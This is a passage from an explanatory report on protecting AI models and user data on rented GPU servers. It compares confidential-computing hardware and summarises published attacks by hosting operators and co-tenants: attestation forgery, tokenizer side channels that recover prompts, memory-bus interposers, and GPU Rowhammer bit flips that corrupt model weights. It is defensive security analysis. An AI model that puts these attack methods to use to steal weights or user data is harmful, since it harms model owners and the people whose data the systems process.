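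The review covers a design at one point in time, so as evidence it is closer to a type 1 SOC 2 report than to a type 2. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, overstates the review by citing it as third-party verification of how AWS implemented its restrictions on operators.

AWS has since produced stronger evidence for one of the excluded parts. The Nitro Isolation Engine, launched in 2026, is the component of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart from one another and from AWS's operators. Wilson reports 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification, including that no unauthorised information flows between virtual machines. The proof covers every run of the program, which testing can't do, but it doesn't cover the chips underneath or the software on the cards.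 AWS offers the component on servers with its own Graviton5 processor, so customers renting NVIDIA GPUs shouldn't assume they have the same protection.

Customers can also lock out their own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes machine images that customers can configure so that nobody, including their own engineers, can access the running system. For the CV-screening company, this would remove access for the people its own SOC 2 auditor examined.

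A neocloud that buys standard servers can't easily copy Nitro, because AWS designs its own cards, chips and hypervisor. But the neocloud can buy processors with confidential computing built in.

### Processors that encrypt the guest's memory

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP both create confidential virtual machines. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The processor generates a temporary key for each protected guest. A circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts everything the guest writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the guest reads it back. The hypervisor still decides when the guest runs and how much memory it gets, but it never has the key. An administrator who saved the guest's private memory to a file would get ciphertext.

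Devices can't read the private memory either, which should shut out the memory-reading network cards described earlier. To send data to a disk or the network, the guest encrypts it and then copies it to a staging buffer, a shared area of ordinary memory that the device can read. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, note that TDX users must set up disk encryption themselves.

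A GPU is harder to protect because it has to compute on the data as well as carry it. On an ordinary server, the host can access the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage locations that govern how it behaves. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its Hopper chips, which include the H100. In this mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory. Data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU, through staging buffers.

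Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read the whole register space of an H100 from the host, with about four million reads. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA presumably leaves these locations readable so that the host can manage the GPU, but it has not published what most of them do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain.

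Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a way to use accelerators with no confidential mode, by attaching them to a protected environment on the main processor. They call this "not airtight" because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

### A confidential start-up, step by step

Suppose the CV-screening company rents a confidential virtual machine with one H100. It has stored its model in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a key service on its own premises. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the GPU's part of the start-up by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for releasing the key. Together, the steps are roughly these:

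1. The neocloud's hypervisor starts the virtual machine in protected mode. The processor creates the memory key and records a measurement of the guest software. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters the software at all.
2. The neocloud attaches a GPU in confidential mode, a setting that takes effect only after the GPU resets. Security processors on the GPU check the signatures on its firmware before running it, and the firewall closes.
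3. The GPU driver inside the guest and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From this they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic, such as commands and bulk data. A counter in the encryption stops the host from recording a message and sending it again later.
4. The guest asks the GPU for an attestation report. The GPU signs its measurements with a key that it derives partly from a secret fused into the chip at the factory. Software in the guest traces the signature back to NVIDIA, asks NVIDIA's online service whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If everything matches, the guest can switch the GPU to its ready state.
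5. The guest obtains a second report, from the processor, which contains the guest's own measurement and a new public key. It sends this to the company's key service over an encrypted connection that passes through the neocloud's host.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the image the company built. If they match, it encrypts the model's key with the guest's public key and sends it back. Only this guest can decrypt it.
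7. The guest decrypts the model in its private memory and encrypts it again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts it inside the protected region. The system can now score CVs.

If an administrator at the neocloud adds a spying program to the guest image, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the key. An ordinary GPU, or one with altered firmware, fails at the fourth step. The key service can require the GPU's report as well as the processor's. If it doesn't, the guest software has to reject a bad GPU, and relying on that is reasonable only if the company has made sure that the software contains the check.

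Unlike an audit, these reports apply to the machine the company is using now. The company can collect new ones each time the system starts and keep them in its technical documentation. An assessor could check them for evidence that confidential computing is on and correctly configured. The reports don't identify the neocloud's hypervisor, so the company still can't tell which version is running, but this matters much less when the memory is encrypted.

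Some information still leaks. Gu and colleagues examined six paths between the guest and the GPU and found that most of the data was encrypted but some details about it were not. The host can see when the driver sends commands and can estimate the size of large transfers from their timing. It may also be able to reorder, repeat or drop some commands by changing the unencrypted pointers that organise the queue. When the guest wipes GPU memory, a malicious host could tamper with the unprotected signal that the job is finished. The researchers could not fully check the path that carries the model and the CVs because NVIDIA's software for it is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. None of these leaks revealed a CV or a model's weights, though other researchers have broken parts of the underlying protections in laboratory attacks.

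### Protecting the model and the CVs separately

The start-up above protects the model, but the CVs need separate protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of the weights and the secrecy of user data as independent goals, and a system can achieve either one without the other. They distinguish between the owner of the model (in the running example, the CV-screening company), the owner of the data (the employer) and the company that supplies the computers (the neocloud).

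The model's owner encrypts the weights in advance and releases the key only to software it has approved. The protection of user data depends largely on where the user's encrypted connection ends. Suppose the CV-screening company runs its website on an ordinary virtual machine at the neocloud and forwards each CV to a confidential virtual machine for scoring. The website has to decrypt the CVs before forwarding them, so the neocloud's administrators can read them there. The applicants' data would be exposed even though the model is protected and the company could truthfully say that it uses confidential computing.

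To protect the CVs from the neocloud, the company has to end the encrypted connection inside the protected machine. In one version, the employer's software checks the machine's attestation report, then encrypts the CV with a public key from that report. In another, a key service holds the key for the CVs and releases it only to an approved guest. The scores need the same protection when they are sent back.

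An employer might also want assurance that the CV-screening company itself can't read or keep the applications. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it handles the applications properly, so somebody has to read its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to audit the code and confirm that the running program was built from it, ideally through a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The company can share this code without giving away its model if it writes the program as a generic loader that contains no weights or secrets.

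Few employers would do all this for a CV-screening tool. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs, so the protected program can't discard every record of what it processes. It would have to encrypt the logs before they left the machine, and someone would have to hold the decryption key.

### Who must still be trusted

Confidential computing replaces trust in the hosting company's staff with trust in other parties, starting with the chip makers. Intel or AMD designs the processor that holds the memory key. NVIDIA puts the identity secret in each GPU, supplies the firmware and publishes the values that customers check it against. If NVIDIA signed a malicious version and listed it as good, the GPU would still pass the customer's check. Outsiders can't easily inspect the design because most of the firmware is closed.

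Whoever checks the attestation reports and holds the key is just as important. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

- The hosting company's own key service is the most convenient. But the hosting company could bypass the access policy and use the key itself, and an intruder who took over the customer's administrator account could edit the policy.
- A service on the model owner's own machine removes these risks. The owner then has to build it securely, protect its connection to the guest and check the reports correctly, and each of these is easy to get wrong.
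- A service inside the protected environment means that the key never leaves it. This is difficult to build because such environments may have no permanent storage. Under the RAND Corporation's security levels for model weights, the top two levels effectively require this option.

A CV-screening company that uses confidential virtual machines but keeps its keys in the neocloud's key service therefore still has to trust the neocloud.

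The company must also trust everyone who wrote the guest software, which for a whole virtual machine means many people. Chrapek and colleagues note that TDX requires trust in the guest's entire operating system, whereas Intel's older SGX technology can protect a single application with a much smaller layer beneath it. A bug in the guest could let in an attacker from outside, and memory encryption wouldn't help. If the guest runs an operating-system image that the neocloud maintains, the neocloud can again read everything, unless the company has examined that image and approved its measurement.

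Old guest images are a less obvious danger. If the company replaces an image to fix a security flaw, the key service must stop accepting the old image's measurement. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host could start the old image, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw to get the model.

The hosting company can still cut off the guest, so the risk assessment has to cover outages. It can also copy the encrypted model and keep it in case someone later steals the key or breaks the encryption. Its technicians still have physical access to the hardware. Gu and colleagues' threat model excludes the most sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, because these are difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

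### Hopper and Blackwell

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. On Hopper, confidential mode at first worked with only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe. According to Gu and colleagues, this mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. It relies on giving the whole group of connected GPUs to a single tenant, which keeps other customers away from the links but doesn't protect the data from someone who could tap the links.

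Blackwell, the next generation, adds encryption on the NVLink connections. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured its effect on the performance of servers with eight B200s. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran confidential tenants on a B300 server, which an operator can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Different customers can then use parts of the same server in confidential mode.

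| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Unencrypted behind a firewall, per Gu and colleagues | Sources disagree; probably the same |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted on the B200 |
| Several GPUs for one tenant | The whole connected group | Groups of one, two, four or eight on the B300 |

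Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts data in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid say it does. Yin and Wang say a firewall protects the memory instead, as Gu and colleagues found for Hopper. Yin and Wang's measurements are consistent with a firewall, since long calculations on a B300 ran at practically the same speed in either mode. The speeds don't rule out encryption, because Intel's processors slow down by only a few percent when they encrypt their memory. But Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee without testing it, and their list of the encrypted boundaries that cause slowdowns doesn't include GPU memory. The firewall account is therefore more likely to be right. NVIDIA has published few technical specifications for the feature, which may be why outsiders describe it differently.

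The answer makes little difference against a dishonest hypervisor administrator, because a working firewall blocks the host. It matters more against someone who can probe the hardware. The H100, B200 and B300 have their memory inside the same package as the processor, where it is hard to reach. The RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper Blackwell card that Yin and Wang also tested, uses separate memory chips on the circuit board.

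In a B300 system, the GPUs communicate through switches, and a program called Fabric Manager controls which GPUs can reach each other by setting the routes. The hosting company runs this program on the host, outside every tenant's protected machine. A tenant can verify its processor, its GPUs and some signs that the connections are healthy, but Yin and Wang found that it can't verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the company has configured it or what routes it has set.

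A tenant with four of the eight GPUs therefore has to trust the hosting company to keep its group separate from the neighbour's. Yin and Wang successfully ran isolated tenants side by side, but on a server whose operator wanted the isolation to work. If the links are encrypted, a wrong route shouldn't by itself reveal the data, though it could still interrupt the service. The CV-screening company has no neighbour on its server because it rents all eight GPUs. It should still list Fabric Manager in its risk assessment, because attestation doesn't cover this part of the neocloud's software.

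### What the protection costs

The published measurements range from under 1% of a server's output to nearly 40%.

| Study | Set-up | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 on one Intel processor, TDX against bare metal | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Yin and Wang | RTX Pro 6000, standard serving software | About 10% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, standard serving software | 13–27% |
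| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard serving software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched and tuned software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned, same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

In both Blackwell studies, confidential mode slowed communication with the GPU but not the GPU's calculations. Yin and Wang found that data moved from the processor to a B300 at 11 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, down from 55. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to start a piece of work on the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. Standard serving software sends many small instructions and transfers because they take almost no time on an ordinary server. The relative loss is larger on faster GPUs, because they finish calculating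 sooner while communication takes just as long.

Software changes can recover much of the speed lost to confidential mode. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, generating one token took 181 separate instructions, and confidential mode made this 2.4 times slower. When they recorded the whole sequence and submitted it at once, the slowdown fell to 4%. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed on a B300 by changing one setting. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

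Both Blackwell papers come from companies that likely have a commercial interest in confidential computing, though only Asad and Grunseid's headline figures are favorable to it. Asad and Grunseid compared the two modes on the same machine and disks, and repeated their main eight-GPU measurement. Yin and Wang had a B300 for a limited time and describe their headline figures as single runs, so the large differences they found are more reliable than the exact percentages.

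The 3% figure may be too low for CV screening. It comes from a workload in which the model writes long answers, and Asad and Grunseid warn that the loss can be far larger when inputs are long and outputs are short, as when a system reads a whole CV and returns a score. The company would need to test its own workload, and it should count the engineers' time and any higher rental price, which these benchmarks leave out. But recruiters can usually wait a little longer for a ranked list. If the measured loss is only a few percent, the company will find it hard to argue in its risk assessment that confidential computing was too expensive.

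## Experiments in which the hosting company is the attacker

Confidential computing is worth using only if it withstands a hosting company that tries to bypass it. Several university groups have tested this on their own servers by acting as the hosting company. In some experiments they used only a hypervisor administrator's powers, and in others they also opened the server and attached equipment to its memory.

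The first kind of test follows from the chip makers' own designs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, calls the hostile hypervisor "a worst-case specification". The protection is supposed to hold even if the hypervisor pauses the guest, takes snapshots of it, assigns its physical memory and controls the devices presented to it.

### Software attacks on AMD SEV-SNP

Protected guests on AMD servers depend on a small separate processor inside the chip, which sets up each guest and signs its attestation reports. This security processor also fills in a table in main memory that records the owner of each block of memory, and the rest of the chip checks the table before allowing access. Anyone who can corrupt the table can bypass much of the protection.

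*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) did this without physical access. It assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the boot firmware, both of which are untrusted in AMD's threat model. The boot firmware sets some of the routing rules for the chip's internal network and should then lock them, but the security processor did not check that it had. The researchers left the rules unlocked and diverted the security processor's messages while it was filling in the table. The table stayed blank, but the server still started normally.

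On a server with an EPYC 9135 processor, the team then switched on a debugging feature in a guest that had already passed attestation. The feature lets the hypervisor use the security processor to decrypt the guest's memory. Each attempt had an even chance of working, and over 1,006 runs the attack took about two attempts and 1.6 milliseconds on average. The guest could not detect the failed attempts. In a second demonstration, the team started an altered guest image and made its attestation report match the original's. This worked every time. The second result would probably be worse for the CV-screening company, because its key service would receive the expected measurement and release the model's key to software that the neocloud had changed.

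AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and lists fixes for its main server chips, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The advisory describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 chips, but its table also gives fixes for two older generations, which the researchers could not test because they had no suitable motherboard. AMD's score counts a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with an attack that let the hypervisor read any part of the guest's memory.

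*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reached a similar result with control of the hypervisor alone. Processor cores keep recent data in small, fast memories called caches, and the chip normally ensures that the security processor sees the latest version. The researchers found a setting that let the hypervisor turn this coordination off. When the security processor then wrote a guest's security settings to main memory, data that the hypervisor had left in the caches would later overwrite them. This let the researchers read and write a guest's memory after the guest had passed attestation. They could also make a guest lose freshly generated random numbers, which would weaken any encryption keys made from them.

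The attack worked on the EPYC 9124 and 9135, from the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations. The project page, *Staleus* (2026), reports a 100% success rate without the attacker running any code inside the guest. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates the flaw 4.0 and states that practical exploitation depends on a race condition, which requires exact timing. The two accounts may describe different versions of the attack. AMD's summary refers to a report with another title and mentions only lost updates and corrupted data, whereas the published paper describes full access to memory. The paper's tests are the better guide to the current risk.

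*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a third attack in the same family, which makes the security processor write values the attacker has chosen. All three attacks exploit settings of the chip's internal network that AMD left open to software it does not trust, so other settings may have the same problem.

The fourth attack on AMD chips came from a different group and targets a different part of the processor. Many servers use simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which one physical core runs two programs at once as if it were two cores. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found an undocumented setting that the two halves of a core share. A hypervisor can change this setting from one half to shift the stack pointer of a guest running on the other. Programs use the stack pointer to find their current working data, so moving it can make a program skip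 a check or return to the wrong place.

Zhang and colleagues report that the effect is deterministic and that it worked on fully patched Zen 5 chips. They used it to build four complete attacks on protected guests. One recovered a private encryption key, one logged in over the network without the password, and two gained full administrator rights inside the guest. In a statement that SecurityWeek quotes, they conclude that isolation between guests and the host "can no longer be relied upon".

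AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the same flaw as low (3.2) on one version of the standard severity scale and medium (4.6) on a newer one. AMD released a fix in July 2025, six months before it published the advisory, so "fully patched" presumably describes the chips at the time the researchers tested them. The advisory lists the two oldest EPYC series as unaffected, probably because they do not support SEV-SNP.

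The ratings are low partly because the scale lowers a flaw's score if the attacker needs administrator rights. This makes sense on an ordinary server, where an administrator has little left to gain. But confidential computing is meant to protect against administrators, so a system provider that ranks its security updates by score would give these flaws too low a priority.

Schlüter and colleagues also note that reporting such flaws can alert the possible attackers first. In this threat model those are the hosting companies, which must hear of a flaw before their customers do because they have to install the fixes. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, released its main fixes by mid-December and published the advisory in April 2026. A dishonest hosting company that studied the updates could have had a head start of about four months.

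### Reading prompts on Intel TDX

Intel's processors have no separate security processor of this kind, and the Staleus paper states that its attack does not apply to TDX. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses side channels, indirect signals such as timing, to learn what a TDX guest is doing without reading its memory. The host still manages the guest's memory and shares the processor's caches with it. The host can work out which memory locations the guest uses, and in what order, by temporarily withholding blocks of memory and checking the caches.

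Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into short pieces, or tokens, and looks up a number for each one in a table. The order of these lookups can reveal the text, because each token has its own place in the table and an observer who knows the layout can match the sequence of places to the words. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, and the vocabulary is usually public if the company has adapted an open model.

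Hornetz and colleagues confirmed the underlying signals on three generations of Intel Xeon processors and ran the full attack on the newest, a Xeon 6736P. The guest used the open-source program llama.cpp to serve two small models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The attacker observed the processing of each prompt only once.

| Test | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
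| Average similarity of recovered questions to the originals | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Profiles with complete card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The last two rows come from 500 invented personal profiles containing names, home addresses, email addresses and card details. The researchers used another language model to tidy the recovered questions but not the profiles. The attack recovered home addresses less reliably than shorter items. Some of those failures were trivial, such as a slash in place of a full stop, so the scores understate what a human reader could learn.

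Confidential mode on a GPU does not stop this attack, because tokenizing typically happens on the main processor before the GPU receives anything. Hornetz and colleagues argue this from how the software works. In their tests the model also ran on the main processor, so they have not demonstrated the attack on a server with a GPU. The argument is still convincing, because moving the later calculations to a GPU doesn't change how the tokenizer looks up words.

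The attacker must first find the table in the guest's memory, which is the harder part of the attack. The search took about six hours and around 4,000 of the attacker's own prompts, and its result stays valid until the service restarts. An administrator at the neocloud could perhaps send these prompts by opening a customer account with the CV-screening company, though any instructions the company adds to each CV would complicate the search. The attacker would also have to adapt the method if the company used different serving software. Reading a prompt is then quick. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 for Gemma, which a user would hardly notice.

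In November 2025, the researchers reported their findings to Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Intel excludes side channels of this kind from its threat model for TDX and leaves software developers to deal with them. But it has made some of them harder to exploit, for example by preventing the host from stepping through a guest one instruction at a time.

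A developer can counter this attack with a table whose lookups all look the same from outside. In the researchers' test, such a table was 52 to 369 times slower, but each lookup still took only microseconds, so the model's own work would take up most of the time for a short prompt. A CV is longer, and Hornetz and colleagues think long inputs need a more efficient method. The CV-screening company could also tokenize the text on its own premises and send the encrypted tokens to the neocloud. A program inside the guest could watch for the unusual memory faults that the attack causes.

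### Attacks with hands on the server

Three projects from autumn 2025 attacked the wires between the processor and its memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The data on these wires is encrypted, but current server processors encrypt a given value at a given address the same way every time. Someone who records the traffic can therefore recognise when a value recurs, and in some programs the pattern of repeats reveals a secret.

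WireTap, from researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, used this weakness against Intel's older SGX technology. On an Intel server with DDR4 memory, the team recovered the key that signs the machine's attestation reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000, partly because they bought it second-hand.

Battering RAM came from researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and the University of Lübeck. Its interposer, which cost about $50, carries memory traffic normally while the server starts, then redirects some memory addresses to places that the attacker controls. AMD had added a start-up check against this sort of redirection after an earlier attack, but the interposer passes because it waits until the check has finished. The team used it to read and write protected memory under SGX and to defeat attestation under SEV-SNP. It works only with DDR4.

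Newer servers, including those that combine TDX with confidential GPUs, use DDR5 memory. The WireTap researchers and others extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail, again for less than $1,000. They recovered Intel attestation keys and used them to forge reports for both SGX and TDX, which share part of their signing system. On an AMD server, they recovered a signing key from inside a protected guest. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor was switched on, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the encrypted data off the memory bus.

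All three attacks also require control of the server's software. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD's response to Battering RAM, describes a privileged attacker with physical access to the main board. In the running example, the landlord's technician can open the server but has no login to the host, while the neocloud's administrator has the login but may never visit the building. The two would have to cooperate, or the neocloud would have to send its own engineer. A company that owns both the servers and the building would have to create this separation itself.

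### How a stolen processor key undermines the GPU

A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than one stolen CV because the thief can use it on other machines. Suppose a dishonest administrator has extracted the key of a genuine Intel server. The administrator starts the CV-screening company's guest image in an ordinary virtual machine, with no memory encryption, and uses the stolen key to sign a report stating that it runs under TDX. The signature is valid, so the company's key service sends the key that decrypts the model. The administrator can now read the model and every CV that arrives.

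The GPU's own attestation doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the design described earlier, software inside the guest checks the GPU's report, and here the administrator controls the guest. If the company's key service requires the GPU's report directly, the administrator can forward a genuine one from a GPU, perhaps in another machine, unless something ties it to the processor's report. TEE.fail undermines confidential GPUs by breaking the processor's attestation of the software around them, while the GPU's key remains secure in its chip.

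The administrator would not need to tamper with the neocloud's servers, since a key from a privately bought machine would also carry a valid Intel certificate. The customer could accept reports only from processors on a list of the neocloud's machines. This would stop an outsider or a lone employee with a private server, but the neocloud supplies the list, so the customer could not rely on it if the whole neocloud were dishonest.

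Gu and colleagues, who studied the GPU side, also conclude that the GPU's protection depends on the security of the protected guest. They considered an attacker who could control the host, reflash the GPU's firmware, use the management controller and move GPUs from one guest to another. The leaks they found between the guest and the GPU, described earlier, exposed no model or user data. They warn, however, that anyone who compromises the guest effectively undermines the GPU's protection, because the guest holds all the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU.

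Their test machine had eight H100s and two EPYC 9634 processors. These processors belong to the 9004 series, which AMD lists among the chips that needed fixes for Fabricked, Staleus and StackWarp. On an unpatched server of this type, a hypervisor could use one of these attacks to take the CVs from the guest without touching the GPU.

Encrypting the link to the GPU makes some older attacks harder. Gu and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed neural networks by intercepting unencrypted traffic on the memory and GPU connections. A technician with suitable equipment could attempt this on an ordinary rented server, where confidential mode is off.

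### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD does not plan to fix Battering RAM or TEE.fail, two memory attacks that researchers demonstrated on its chips. It considers physical attacks of this kind outside the threat model for SEV-SNP, as it stated in its response to Battering RAM and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail. Intel takes the same position on attacks that tap or alter the memory connection.

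The chip makers have a reasonable technical argument. Early versions of SGX could detect altered or replayed memory, but only in a small protected area, far too small for a language model. Intel gave up that protection to make SGX usable across whole servers. Restoring it would probably require new chips and slow down memory for every customer, including the many who worry mainly about software attacks. AMD and Intel also publish which attacks they exclude, so a careful buyer can find out.

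Critics reply that buyers expect protection from an untrusted data centre, and that the company running the data centre has physical access to the machines. Hornetz and colleagues summarise the promise of these products as "a malicious cloud operator cannot inspect or alter guest-private memory". That promise has no exception for an operator who tampers with the hardware, so a buyer who reads only the sales description could easily conclude that the technicians are no longer a security risk.

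Specialists differ on which physical attacks the threat model covers. Gu and colleagues describe a model that they say NVIDIA's design inherits from Intel and AMD. It includes attackers with physical access to the host and excludes only the most sophisticated physical methods. That would seem to cover an attack using a $50 circuit board in a memory socket, but AMD excludes such attacks. A system provider that combines an AMD processor with an NVIDIA GPU should therefore use AMD's broader exclusion in its risk assessment.

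The critics have the better argument about what customers should be told, and the chip makers have the better argument about what current hardware can do. If the firmware is current, confidential computing can free the CV-screening company from having to trust the neocloud's hypervisor administrators for most purposes. The company must still trust anyone who can both open the server and control its software. It should state this in the file and cite locks, escorts and inspections as the evidence for that trust.

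AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described another attack that requires physical access and could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD called the attack out of scope but had already released fixes as an additional precaution. A firmware update can fix a flaw in firmware, but the way the memory controller encrypts data is much harder to change in chips already sold.

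The exclusion of side channels is harder to defend in principle, because TDXRay's attacker is a hypervisor, the adversary that TDX is supposed to stop. AMD likewise excludes attacks in which a hypervisor watches which memory blocks a guest uses. The practical defence is that shared caches leak in too many ways for a chip maker to promise to stop every leak. But few companies that deploy a language model know that their tokenizer needs special protection against these leaks.

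### What has been fixed

| Attack | Hardware tested | Access needed | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | AMD EPYC 9135 | Hypervisor and boot firmware | AMD firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | AMD EPYC 9124 and 9135 | Hypervisor | AMD firmware, November and December 2025 |
| StackWarp | AMD chips up to Zen 5 | Hypervisor, with SMT on | AMD microcode, July 2025 |
| TDXRay | Three Intel Xeons | Hypervisor | Outside Intel's threat model; developers can change the tokenizer |
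| WireTap | Intel server with DDR4 | Server's memory and software | Outside Intel's threat model |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Server's memory and software | Outside both threat models; AMD plans no fix |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Server's memory and software | Outside both threat models; AMD plans no fix |

The dates show when AMD released the fixes, usually to server manufacturers. The hosting company still has to install them, so a tenant depends on the possible attacker for protection. Attestation lets the tenant check what is installed, because AMD's reports include the firmware and microcode versions. AMD publishes the lowest safe version for Fabricked, and for StackWarp on most affected chips, so the CV-screening company can set its key service to refuse anything older. AMD gives no such number for Staleus, but on the affected chips the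 fix came in the same firmware packages as the one for Fabricked, so the check for Fabricked probably covers both.

This check is reliable only if the key that signs the report stays secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan chips, part of the older 7003 series. As the title suggests, someone with that secret could presumably make an insecure machine appear up to date. A company that rents confidential machines would do well to ask for a newer generation.

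### What laboratory results leave open about staff

These experiments show what a hosting company could do with particular hardware and firmware, but they don't measure how often anyone tries it. The researchers owned the machines, chose the software and could start again after a crash. Schlüter and colleagues decided not to test Fabricked on a rented cloud server, because cloud companies restrict changes to firmware and a mistake could have permanently disabled the machine.

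The cost of the equipment is also a poor guide to how likely an attack is. Someone has to design the $50 interposer, shut down a server to fit it, and explain the interruption. But researchers have published the code for several of these attacks, so the next attacker needs less skill. The value of the target matters too. Few people would go to this trouble for a set of CVs, though some might for the weights of a leading AI model.

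A lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, since a victim of Fabricked sees nothing unusual from inside the guest. The way the neocloud divides its work would be better evidence, because Fabricked requires someone who can change both the boot firmware and the hypervisor. At a large cloud company, separate teams may handle these, each with its own approvals. At a small neocloud, one engineer may do both jobs and also replace failed memory modules in the data centre.

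## Tests of the isolation between tenants

A customer, like an engineer at a small neocloud, could gain the hypervisor's powers, and would not need a job there or a stolen password to do so. Public clouds rent to almost anyone, and a customer who breaks out of a virtual machine or container and takes over the host can do whatever an administrator can do to the other tenants on it.

On any reading of Article 15 of the AI Act, this customer is an "unauthorised third party", so the doubt about the neocloud's own staff does not apply. A system provider using shared infrastructure must therefore consider how well the hosting company keeps its tenants apart. Researchers have tested this separation in the laboratory and, in 2026, on live GPU clouds.

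### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. A program that rapidly reads the same rows many thousands of times can disturb the charge in adjacent rows and flip bits there, even in memory it has no permission to change. Researchers first found this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory over a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU.

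"GPUHammer: Rowhammer Attacks on GPU Memories are Practical" reports eight bits that an attacker could flip in the memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. The attacker and the victim shared the GPU by time-slicing, and the attacker got part of the victim's model placed on one of these bits. One flip in the right place makes a single weight enormously larger. This reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.08%, and four other models did just as badly. Employers would soon notice if a CV-screening model became this inaccurate, so the attack is better suited to sabotage than to quietly raising one candidate's score.

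GPUHammer worked only with the card's error correction switched off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit, but on this kind of card it takes up about 6.5% of the memory, slows AI workloads by 3% to 10%, and is off by default. In a July 2025 notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA said the researchers had shown that error correction solves the problem.

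That advice held for about a year. In August 2026 the Toronto group behind GPUHammer disclosed a much stronger attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Memory chips have a built-in defence that tracks heavily used rows, and attackers divert it by also reading decoy rows. GPUThor spends far less of its time on the decoys. On an A6000 with error correction off, it produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

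With so many flips, some fall close together. The card's error correction repairs one flip in each 16-byte block and detects two, but it can treat three flips as one and change the wrong bit without reporting an error. The researchers could exploit even a detected double flip, because the GPU kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after the error. They aimed the flips at the GPU's page table, which determines what memory each program can reach, and used the altered entry to gain root access to the server. The attack took less than two minutes, after four days spent finding suitable bits.

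The researchers got root with double flips only on servers whose IOMMU was off. A single triple flip was enough to get root with the IOMMU on, but hammering four memory banks for about a day or more each produced only one.

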